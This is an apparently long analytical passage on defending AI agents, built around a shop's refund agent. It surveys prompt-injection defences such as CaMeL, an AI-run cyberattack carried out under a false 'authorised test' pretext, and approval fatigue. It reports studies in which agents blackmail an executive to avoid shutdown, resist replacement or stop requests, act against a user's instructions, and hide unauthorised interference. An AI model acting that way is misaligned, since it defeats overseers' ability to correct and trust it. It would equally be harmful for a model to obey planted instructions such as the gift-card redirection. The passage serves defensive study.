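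Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, explain how the parts fit together. In the refund case, the privileged model would see only the manager's request and would write a short program to carry it out. The program would take the order number from each message, look up the payments, and refund one of any two identical charges. The quarantined model would then read the customer's message and the receipt to find the order number. It can't call the refund tool, so the hidden line can't start an action or add a step to the program.

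The line could still corrupt a value. If the program used the quarantined model to find out where to send the money, the model might return the gift card number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its origin and who may access it, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. The shop's policy could require a refund's destination to come from the payment records. Since the gift card number comes from a customer's file, CaMeL would block the payment.

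According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default rejects any tool call whose inputs contain untrusted data, even indirectly. Under that rule the agent could not refund anyone who had supplied an order number. The shop would need an exception, perhaps for order numbers that belong to the account of the customer who wrote the message.

Tallam and Miller suggest relaxing the rule according to risk. Reading would need only a basic check of where the data came from. Changes within the user's own environment would need a quick confirmation if any input was untrusted, and irreversible or external actions would need the full checks and a stronger form of approval. The shop could combine this with its statuses. A refund would stay on the permitted list if every detail other than the order number came from the shop's own records, and would move to hold otherwise.

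### How well the separation works

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%) in an adapted version of the test, though none of 629 attacks on it succeeded. The paper's own defence completed 59 tasks (61%) and kept the share of successful attacks low.

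The two figures for CaMeL may differ because of the models used or the software that connected CaMeL to the test. SecureClaw's developers were also comparing CaMeL with their own system, which is a reason for some caution. But both figures suggest that CaMeL leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished.

None of the 629 attempts succeeded, but if they were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 new attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it than this test result, because an instruction that never reaches the planning model can't change the plan.

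Whether the extra security is worth the lost work depends on what an attacker could gain. Suppose the rates from the SecureClaw test applied to 200 honest refund requests a day. CaMeL would complete about 62 fewer than SecureClaw, and if each took £2 worth of a manager's time, the difference would cost £124 a day. To justify that, CaMeL would have to prevent about seven more thefts of £18 every day. If a successful attack could cost £50,000, perhaps by exporting the customer database, preventing one every 400 days would be enough. The shop might reasonably use the stricter design for the database and a looser one for small refunds.

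Newer models remain vulnerable in some configurations. *AutoDojo* (June 2026), a benchmark, tested defences on five models. In one configuration, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89.5% of tasks without an attack, but two kinds of attack succeeded 22.6% and 16.5% of the time. In another, GPT-5.4-mini completed 84.2% of tasks, and the attacks succeeded 3.6% and 5.1% of the time. Even a 3.6% success rate would be too high for an agent that reads hundreds of strangers' messages a day and can pay out large sums.

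CaMeL suits work whose steps are easy to foresee, because the privileged model must write its plan before seeing what the agent will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a whole computer. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Refunds are easier to plan this way than an investigation of a slow checkout, where each log the agent reads may change where it should look next.

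*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that protecting each agent separately in a multi-agent system substantially reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed. Extending the protection across all the agents usually reduced it slightly more.

*APPA* (2026) addresses a related problem with strict tracking of untrusted data. An agent that has read one suspicious message may be unable to do anything important afterwards, because everything it produces counts as untrusted. APPA reads untrusted data in a separate branch that can return only answers of a fixed form. The paper reports that it achieved between 64.2% and 91% of the possible useful work, with no successful attacks in 1,320 guarded runs. The tests differed from AgentDojo, so the figures don't show that APPA is better than CaMeL, but they suggest that strict tracking need not reduce useful work as much as it did in the SecureClaw comparison.

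Better scores on these tests would still leave gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that a guarantee based on tracking data holds only where the data is tracked, and tracking is rarely complete. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits CaMeL with full protection for the source of instructions and the flow of data, but CaMeL assumes that tools work as advertised. Attackers have planted over 1,000 malicious add-ons for the agent OpenClaw, and an audit of 42,447 of its add-ons found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

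CaMeL also treats whatever the user types as trusted. If a fraudster persuaded the manager to paste the line about the gift card into the request, the privileged model would treat it as the manager's own instruction. The fraud could also work through the agent's output. Tallam and Miller warn that a summary of a document may repeat a hidden instruction to a person, who then carries it out. Tracing shows where an instruction entered the system, but not whether the person who entered it understood it.

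### Comparing the action with its purpose

The manager presumably wanted to refund customers the shop had overcharged. Sending money to an unknown gift card doesn't clearly do that, which gives the agent a second reason to stop.

This check can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. The agent might find that it could clear the queue fastest by refunding everybody who asked. Each refund under £20 would follow from an instruction the manager really gave, but the manager would not have wanted the result.

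A defence called TaskShield checks each instruction and tool call against the user's stated goal. Qu and colleagues point out that a language model makes this comparison, so an attacker may be able to fool that model too. For example, the hidden line uses the expired card as an excuse to make the gift card look like the only way to refund the customer.

Text can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. Qu and colleagues call protection against this "judgment integrity" and define it with a simple formula. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted material that the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. If δ is an addition to the material that has no bearing on the right answer, then

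J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

An irrelevant addition to a request should not change the agent's decision. At the shop, a customer might write, "Your colleague already confirmed that I was charged twice." The sentence contains no command, so tracing instructions wouldn't catch it, but it could still lead the agent to pay. The shop could test for this by adding such sentences to old requests and counting how many decisions change. None of the defences Qu and colleagues examined fully protects judgement, tools, data and the source of instructions together.

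A principal may also lie about the purpose of a task. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed what it assessed to be the first large-scale cyberattack carried out largely by an AI model. As Burak Oktenli recounts in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, state-linked attackers led the model to treat the work as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations, including finding weaknesses and collecting passwords, and people took part at only a handful of points.

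The earlier checks would probably not have stopped this attack. The attackers were the model's users, so the instructions came from people the model was supposed to serve, not from text hidden in a document. They lied about their purpose and supplied the only evidence for it. A model that compared each step with the stated purpose would have found a match, because an authorised security test involves many of the same steps as a real intrusion.

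A better check would use evidence that the person making the request doesn't control. Security testers normally have an agreement with the owner of the systems they test. Before probing a system, an agent could require the owner's confirmation, obtained through contact details that the requester didn't supply. An honest engineer at the shop might tell the agent to try thousands of passwords on a supplier's website to test its security, but only the supplier could authorise the test.

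Oktenli argues that an attacker who shapes a model's inputs can often shape what it treats as permitted, so the binding check should be outside the model. That would help only if the outside check had better evidence about the purpose, because a separate program that read only the same false story could make the same mistake.

### Confirming the object

The agent still has to verify that the checkout charged the customer twice. It should find both charges in the payment records, confirm that they belong to order 4417, and make sure that nobody has already refunded one of them. If the records show two charges of £18 to a card that is still valid, the customer's complaint is true, the line about the expired card is false, and the agent can refund the original card.

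Identifying a payment or account is easier than identifying an aircraft because the shop gives each one a unique number. The danger is that the agent will match a person's words to the wrong numbers. If an engineer told it to delete "the test accounts", the agent might choose the 40,000 accounts from the night of the slow checkout, which have no orders and look artificial. Before deleting anything, it should list the accounts it found and give the total. An engineer who meant forty accounts would immediately notice the mistake.

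Some payment systems tie a permission to the exact transaction. *Provable Authority* describes one, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate that includes a hash of the transaction's contents. A hash is a short code computed from those contents, and it changes if they do. If the manager signed a mandate for £18 to the original card and the hidden line caused the agent to substitute the gift card, the hashes would not match and the payment would fail.

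A matching hash doesn't prevent somebody from using the same mandate twice, so some newer designs make each permission work only once. The protocol in *Provable Authority* also reserves the money against any overall limit before it issues the permission. Suppose the shop allows £200 of refunds a night and the agent has already paid £190. If the agent processes two £10 refunds at the same time, each may appear to fit within the limit, but together they would bring the total to £210. Reserving the first £10 before considering the second refund prevents this.

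The object approved may no longer be the right one when the agent acts. The customer's bank might reverse the duplicate charge while the refund waits in a queue, and the customer would then get the money twice. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* deals with such changes by giving each authorisation a version number and rejecting any action whose version is out of date. For refunds, the simplest protection is to reread the payment record immediately before paying.

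Even then, the records may be wrong. A refund based on a corrupted payment log would pass all five checks. The limit on the night's total would contain the loss, but the agent would need another source, such as the bank's records, to find the error.

### How this differs from identifying an aircraft

Identifying a target and verifying an instruction both involve deciding whether to act on incomplete evidence, but the evidence and the ways it can fail are quite different.

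| | Air defence | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is in doubt | What an object is | Who sent an instruction, whether they may give it and what they meant |
| Main evidence | Radar, transponder replies, flight path and sight | Text, and the credentials that come with it |
| Source of orders | Known posts in a chain of command | Principals, whose messages arrive mixed with material from strangers |
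| Faking the evidence | An enemy has to send an aircraft or missile, or interfere with signals | Anyone who can send a message can try, many times |
| How long the answer lasts | An aircraft usually keeps its identity for the whole flight | A principal's intent may change with each action |
| Settling a doubt | The crew may have only seconds | The agent can usually ask the principal |

The fifth row is perhaps the most important for permissions. Once a crew has correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, the identification normally holds until the aircraft lands. But a manager's approval of one refund doesn't cover the next, and the manager may no longer want even the first if the customer has just withdrawn the complaint. The shop can therefore verify the manager's identity once per session, but it has to check the purpose and the object each time.

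The table may make air defenders' work look too simple, because they also have to infer intent. US rules of engagement allow a unit to defend itself against a hostile act or against demonstrated hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent attack. Identifying an aircraft doesn't establish the intent of whoever is flying it. An airliner may have been hijacked, and an enemy pilot may be trying to defect. The crew of the Vincennes was judging intent as well as identity when it concluded that Flight 655 was preparing to attack.

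Physical evidence and text also overlap. An encrypted IFF reply is a message, and the crew trusts it for much the same reason that a payment service accepts a signed token. Both show that the sender has a secret key, but not what the sender intends to do.

These objections narrow the difference, but the two kinds of intent still matter for different reasons. A crew judges a pilot's intent to decide whether the aircraft is a threat, and it has no duty to carry out the pilot's wishes. If it misjudges, it may shoot down someone harmless. An agent needs to know its principal's intent because it is supposed to do what the principal wants, and if it misunderstands, it may do harm in the principal's name.

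The agent can also refuse an instruction without judging a stranger's intent. The line in the receipt may be an attempted theft, or the customer may have used an old template containing another company's instructions. Either way, a customer's attachment can't authorise a change of card, so the agent can refund the original card.

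## What should replace the self-defence exception

Even under weapons hold, a crew may fire in self-defence without an order, because holding fire would not protect it from an incoming missile. An agent that doubts an instruction can decline it, as the shop's agent does with the line about the gift card. The agent's three tiers have no equivalent exception yet, and whether they need one depends on what the military exception protects.

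### The right and its limits

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe self-defence as both a right and an obligation of unit commanders in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. If there is time, the unit should first try to calm the situation. Any force it uses should be proportionate, meaning that the nature, duration and scope of the response should not exceed what the unit needs to respond decisively. This may be more force than the attacker used.

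Sources differ on whom a unit may defend. The Joint Chiefs include other US forces in the vicinity and anyone else identified in the mission's rules of engagement. The US Air Force's 2025 advisory on airfields leaves the defence of others to special instructions, which may or may not allow it. The advisory describes itself as non-authoritative, and joint doctrine normally prevails where the two conflict, but a crew would still need to read its special instructions before firing to save an ally.

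The right of self-defence normally covers even a friendly missile that directly threatens the unit, because it would kill the crew just as a hostile one would.

### Why an agent should not inherit it

The military right of self-defence protects people. If somebody switches off the shop's agent by mistake, an engineer can restart it with the same model, instructions and records, and the shop loses a few hours' work.

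The rule about friendly missiles would be the worst part to copy. For an agent, the closest equivalent of a friendly missile is a correction from its own principal. An engineer may revoke the agent's password, rewrite its instructions or replace it with a cheaper model. An agent entitled to resist any direct threat could treat all of these as attacks. Intruders also revoke passwords, but rarely. If engineers changed the agent's access 200 times a year and an intruder did so once, an agent that always resisted would be resisting the shop's own engineers in 200 cases out of 201.

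Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces, showed what such resistance might look like. In one test, as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts, the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down later that day. With no other way to achieve their assigned goal, several models threatened to reveal the executive's affair if the shutdown went ahead. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those where it described it as a test. Adding rules to the models' instructions reduced blackmail but didn't prevent it.

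Anthropic has since changed its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail largely to safety training that consisted mostly of chat without tools. In its experiments, training a model on examples of good conduct in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples that also explained the reasons for the conduct reduced misconduct to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test. But it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, so a good score on the blackmail test is weak evidence of how an agent will respond to other threats to its position.

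Zhang and colleagues tested 15 newer models in 142 scenarios. In each one, a simulated person gave an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. The agents protested, stalled or otherwise resisted in 26.4% of runs. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the cases where agents resisted, the step the principal needed never happened. Resistance was most common, at 69%, when the agent had to give up access or computing power. The simulated person stayed silent after handing over the decision, whereas a real manager might have noticed the delay and insisted. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that models also sometimes failed to obey direct requests to stop.

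Agents also resist to protect things other than themselves. Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, and it resisted in 10% of runs. When the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes, the agent resisted in 54%. The concern for the notes was reasonable, but the agent could have reported the problem and saved the notes without keeping itself running.

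Extending the right to the defence of others would create further problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated agent on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent evidence to a lawyer and later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop acting. In other runs, it helped to hide the payment. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules, a model in this position should refuse to help but not act independently against the user. If the agent had misread the accounts, the founder could not have recalled the warning.

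Another of their scenarios gave research agents a reason to object to an experiment on an AI model. All twelve models interfered without permission in some of their 20 runs. Most told the research team what they had done, but Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so these rates don't show how often agents interfere in ordinary work.

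### Protective actions that need no approval

The agent still needs something safe to do when someone revokes its password overnight and it can't tell whether that was an engineer or a thief. The shop could list a few protective actions that the agent may take even in the hold tier. Each should be easy to undo and should not increase the agent's power.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Does the agent gain power? | Allowed in the hold tier? |
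|---|---|---|---|
| Stop working | Yes, by restarting the agent | No | Yes |
| Give up its own credentials | Yes, by issuing new ones | No, it loses power | Yes |
| Copy its logs to a fixed archive | Yes, by deleting the copy | No, if it can't alter or delete what is there | Yes |
| Alert a named employee | No | No, if the message makes no demands | Yes |
| Change an employee's password | Yes | Yes, it can lock the employee out | No |
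| Copy itself to another server | Only if somebody finds the copy | Yes | No |
| Warn customers | No | Possibly | No |

Stopping can do harm. An agent that halts halfway through a database change may leave the records inconsistent, so engineers should decide in advance where it can safely stop. An attacker may also want the agent to stop. Biyani and colleagues hid a fake emergency stop order in files that agents read during their work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs. The agents had no way to check who had sent the order. The shop's agent should ignore such an order in a customer's file, though it might reasonably alert someone.

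The credentials given up must be the agent's own, because revoking an engineer's would give the agent more control. The shop also can't rely on the agent to give them up, since agents resisted giving up access most in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In 35% of the runs where an agent resisted, it promised to take the required step and never did. An engineer must therefore be able to revoke the credentials without the agent's help.

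Alerts fail the first test, since a message can't be taken back once an employee has read it. They belong on the list anyway because without them the other actions could stop the agent without anyone at the shop knowing why. But the blackmail in Anthropic's study was also a message to a person, so the shop should use a fixed form that gives the time, the event and what the agent has stopped doing, with no room for conditions or threats. The shop should also fix the recipients, and name two people, perhaps an engineer and the company's accountant, in case one of them is the cause of the problem.

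There is a serious argument for letting some agents protect themselves. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) sets out a NATO research group's design for software that fights malware on military vehicles and aircraft. The design includes self-preservation and self-defence because enemy malware would try to find and destroy the agent, which would be of little use if any intruder could switch it off.

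The shop faces the same danger on a smaller scale, but it can protect the agent without giving it a right to resist. Engineers can restrict who may stop the agent, as they do for the payment service. An intruder would then have to defeat the shop's access controls, but the agent would not resist an authorised engineer. Even the NATO group's design lets a controller observe, direct and modify the agent when communications allow.

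The shop can also make corrections less drastic. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's data, the share of runs in which resistance blocked the required step fell from 24% to 12%, although the effect varied between models. The shop loses little by pausing an agent before deciding whether to delete it.

### Isolating an infected machine

A security agent that cuts an infected computer off from the network is a harder case, because it acts on somebody else's machine, not just on itself, and may need to act before anyone can answer a question.

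*PocketAgents* (2026), which presents a set of defensive agents, argues for a fast response because attackers sometimes move faster than staff can sort through alerts. It cites the breach at the credit agency Equifax as an example of the harm a slow response can cause. Commercial products already automate the first response. When Microsoft's Defender for Business detects an attack by a human intruder, it immediately contains the affected device and the user accounts on it, which gives staff more time to deal with the rest of the attack.

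But an exception for emergencies is only as reliable as the system's ability to identify threats, as the loss of the Tornado showed. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested a security agent on 475 real incidents and 319 harmless events. The agent caught 97.1% of the incidents and correctly dismissed 73% of the harmless events, but raised false alarms over the other 85. This is roughly as good as experienced human analysts, who according to the paper catch 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms.

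Only 16% of the agent's alarms in this test were false, because most of the cases were real attacks. But most of the alerts a company receives are harmless. If 10 of 1,000 alerts a month were real attacks, the same error rates would produce about 10 correct alarms and 264 false ones. An agent that isolated a machine after every alarm would be correct about 3.5% of the time.

That may still be good enough for an office laptop. Like a gunner who can't ask, the agent should act when its chance of being right is above H/(H + D), where H is the cost of isolating a healthy machine and D is the loss from leaving an infected one connected until somebody answers. Suppose D is £5,000. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs £50 in lost work, the threshold is about 1%, and the agent should isolate it. If wrongly isolating the checkout server during a sale costs £20,000, the threshold is 80%, and the agent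 should leave it connected and wake an engineer.

Microsoft made a similar distinction this year when it previewed a new form of automatic isolation. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Tests Automatic Device Isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, the preview covers only end-user workstations, and administrators can reconnect a device after investigating. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security agents, instead divides actions by whether they can be reversed. A second agent must check any reversible containment, and irreversible changes to the network always need a person.

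Better evidence would reduce false alarms. *SecODD* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees a server renaming files in bulk, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. Staff were carrying out an approved migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use. The proposed remedies include requiring two independent signs of ransomware and suspending the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical system. If a second sign appeared in 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms, the shop's mistaken isolations would fall from 264 a month to about 13, and the agent would miss one more real attack.

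Agents don't always look for that evidence. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) let four models investigate simulated attacks and isolate computers, block web domains or reset accounts. The models took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of runs. When they acted, they identified the real threat but also hit innocent targets. Only 37.5% to 54.2% of their containment actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target. Stronger models have appeared since, but a model that is better at finding attackers won't necessarily hit fewer innocent targets.

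An attacker could exploit this readiness to act. Barnes warns that planted text could trigger false containment. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warns that under certain conditions an attacker could use Microsoft's new function to disable all of a company's user accounts. Capping containment at perhaps three laptops an hour would limit the damage but slow the response to a fast-spreading infection.

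Isolation can also fail the test of power. If the agent could isolate the engineers' computers, it could cut off the people able to correct it, whether deliberately or because of a false alarm. The shop should prevent the agent from isolating those computers, or the systems that carry alerts and control its permissions. Only a person should be able to exempt a machine from isolation or reconnect an isolated one.

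### Defending the shop without striking back

A security agent should not defend itself as a battery does, by destroying whatever is attacking it, even if it appears to know where the attack is coming from. Intruders often work through computers they have already broken into, so an agent that wiped the attacking machine might destroy another victim's records. The shop also has no authority over that machine, so it cannot delegate any to the agent.

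Even in war, the NATO group (Kott and colleagues) would let its agent take destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, only on the computer where it runs and under rules of engagement. The group accepts that the agent may break a friendly computer, and weighs that risk against the death or destruction that enemy malware could cause. An online shop can rarely use that comparison to justify its agent's mistakes.

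For the shop, the line between defence and striking back should depend on whose system the agent changes. Blocking an attacker's address at the shop's own firewall is defence, even though it affects someone outside, but logging in to the attacker's server to delete stolen card numbers is striking back, even if it might protect customers. The agent can preserve the address and the evidence for a manager to take to the police or the company that hosts the server.

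This also gives the shop a rule for the malicious program that copies customers' card details while everyone is asleep. The agent could block the payment database's connections to unfamiliar addresses and leave the checkout running. That would stop the theft if the program was sending the data to such an address, and an engineer could undo the block in a minute. The shop would have to approve that particular block in advance and test that it doesn't interrupt payments. If the theft continued, the agent would have to wake somebody before doing anything more drastic.

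## Keeping human approval meaningful

Waking a manager to approve an action protects the shop only if the manager reads the request and can tell a good action from a bad one. A manager who approves everything unread only delays the agent. People who answer many such requests tend to stop looking closely, a problem known as approval fatigue.

### How people answer permission requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (early 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands that an ideal approver would accept too. Users also push back at times, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

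Anthropic tested for carelessness more directly by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study without telling them what it would measure. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An engineer guarding a real database may well do better, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to prompts. Those caveats don't as easily explain why the refusal rate fell during a session.

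People did much better in Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven and spent about eight seconds on each decision. The approval requests were few and in plain language, and more than a third were out of bounds, which probably kept people alert. A real agent should overstep much less often. Some of the approvals were also reasonable, such as when 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

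Developers who review agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of 115 practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time.

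Records of actual reviews show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

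Approvers are also poor judges of their own attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes had a defect that the visible tests didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a flawless task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the extra care people take after an obvious failure fades quickly.

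### What a careless approver costs

The basic cost rule assumed that the person who answers is always right. Let m be the share of wrong actions that the approver lets through. As before, q is the chance that an action is right, H the harm if it is wrong, and c the burden of asking. If the approver never refuses a right action, the expected cost of asking is

c + (1 − q)mH.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong action costs the shop £50,000. An agent that acts without asking then costs the shop an average of £50 per action. Asking takes £2 worth of a manager's time. If the manager approves 90% of wrong actions, the average cost, including the manager's time, is £47, so asking saves only £3. If the manager approves 10%, the average cost is £7.

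The difference can change which choice is right. If refusing a justified action costs £20, the shop should ask the careful manager, but it should refuse outright rather than ask the careless one. The hold tier would then be worse than the tight tier, although it looks safer. If a wrong action cost only £10,000, acting without asking would cost £10 on average, while asking the careless manager would cost £11.

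Sending fewer requests may be the cheapest way to make the approver more careful. Suppose the agent sends 100 requests a day, of which ten carry the £50,000 risk and the other 90 could do almost no harm. After so many harmless requests, the manager expects the next one to be harmless too, much as the Patriot crews had learned to trust their software. Moving the 90 to the permitted list saves £180 of the manager's time a day. If it also cuts the share of wrong actions the manager approves from 90% to 10%, it saves another £400 on the remaining ten.

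### What a request should show

Even an attentive person can't judge a request that leaves out the important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went ahead automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

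Sometimes a requested action is dangerous only because of what the agent did earlier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

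Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
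| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from arranging them was uncertain and could be zero. Even with the best version, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions and took twice as long to read it as the short description, so the shop should use it only for requests that justify the extra time.

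A request to delete the 40,000 accounts might contain the following, with some invented details.

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete customer records |
| Object | 40,000 accounts created within one hour, none with an order. A full list is attached, and 312 of the email addresses also appear in the customer list of the shop the company has just bought |
| Origin of the instruction | No employee asked for this. The agent proposed it while investigating the checkout alarm |
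| What cannot be undone | Last night's backup doesn't include these accounts. A copy made at 2:40 can restore the records, but customers who try to log in before then will find their accounts gone |

The software should fill in these lines from the command it is about to run and from the shop's own records, because an agent that has misunderstood the situation will describe its mistake as a sensible step. Hossain and colleagues also take the details from a separate recorder, and check again if the details change after approval.

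Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how an action can be reversed, and requiring an extra confirmation if it can't be. For the deletion, the manager might have to type the number of accounts.

A refusal also needs to be clear. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the user couldn't tell whether it was respecting the refusals or had found a way around them. The shop's manager should therefore be able to choose between "don't delete these accounts" and "leave these accounts alone". The second instruction would also stop the agent from disabling them.

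### Which requests to group

Grouping similar requests reduces interruptions and lets the approver see the total. For example, an agent can ask a manager to approve twenty refunds for double charges in a single request, because the evidence for each is of the same kind. The request should give the total, list the largest and most unusual refunds first, and let the manager remove individual ones. It shouldn't include other kinds of action, since a manager who has glanced at nineteen refunds could easily miss a deletion listed twentieth.

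The manager could check three of the twenty refunds, picked at random, against the bank's records. If a corrupted payment log had made nearly all of them wrong, the manager would almost certainly find out. But if only one were wrong, the manager would miss it 85% of the time, so large refunds need separate requests.

The timing of approval requests also matters in a long job. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that most current agents let users inspect only the finished result. Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because an early mistake can carry through to later ones. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview of the plan and a confirmation before any irreversible step, with drafts and dry runs where the task permits. Since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands, asking for approval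 at those two points might be more effective than thirty prompts in between.

### When a second person should approve

Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they required additional human review for high-risk changes. There is little direct evidence on how many of an agent's mistakes a second approver catches, but the cost rule suggests when one is worthwhile.

Suppose two managers must both approve each action with the £50,000 risk, at £2 per approval, and they make mistakes independently. If each approves 10% of wrong actions, both approve 1%, and the average cost falls from £7 with one manager to £4.50 with two. If each approves 90%, both approve 81%, and the cost falls from £47 to £44.50. The second manager saves £2.50 in either case, but two careless managers still cost far more than one careful manager (£44.50 compared with £7).

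Each manager may also check less carefully because the other is checking. If two careful managers start passing 30% each, the cost rises to £8.50, which is higher than the cost of using one careful manager alone. To prevent this, the software could hide each manager's answer from the other until both have decided.

The shop should require a second person when one mistake could ruin it, since an average hides that risk. It should also require one when the first approver could profit from the action, as with a large refund to a friend, or when a thief with one stolen password could otherwise approve a transfer. The two people should use different evidence, because if both relied on the agent's summary, one false statement could mislead them both. For the 40,000 accounts, an engineer could examine the logs and the backup, while the manager who arranged the purchase of the smaller shop checks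 whether anyone was due to import its customers that night.

### Replacing most prompts with a classifier

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which the classifier approves or blocks most requests in the user's place. In the version described in the engineering account, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without a check. The classifier judges almost everything else in two stages. The first is fast, gives only a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through the case before deciding.

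The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool outputs, where prompt injections usually arrive. Anthropic measured both its false positives and its false negatives.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
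|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between 10% and 30%, because the estimate is based on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as broader consent than it was.

At these rates, if one of the shop's 1,000 actions was wrong, the classifier would block about four harmless actions and have an 83% chance of catching the wrong one. A manager who reviewed the blocked actions would get about five requests instead of 1,000 and would have time to study each one. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer.

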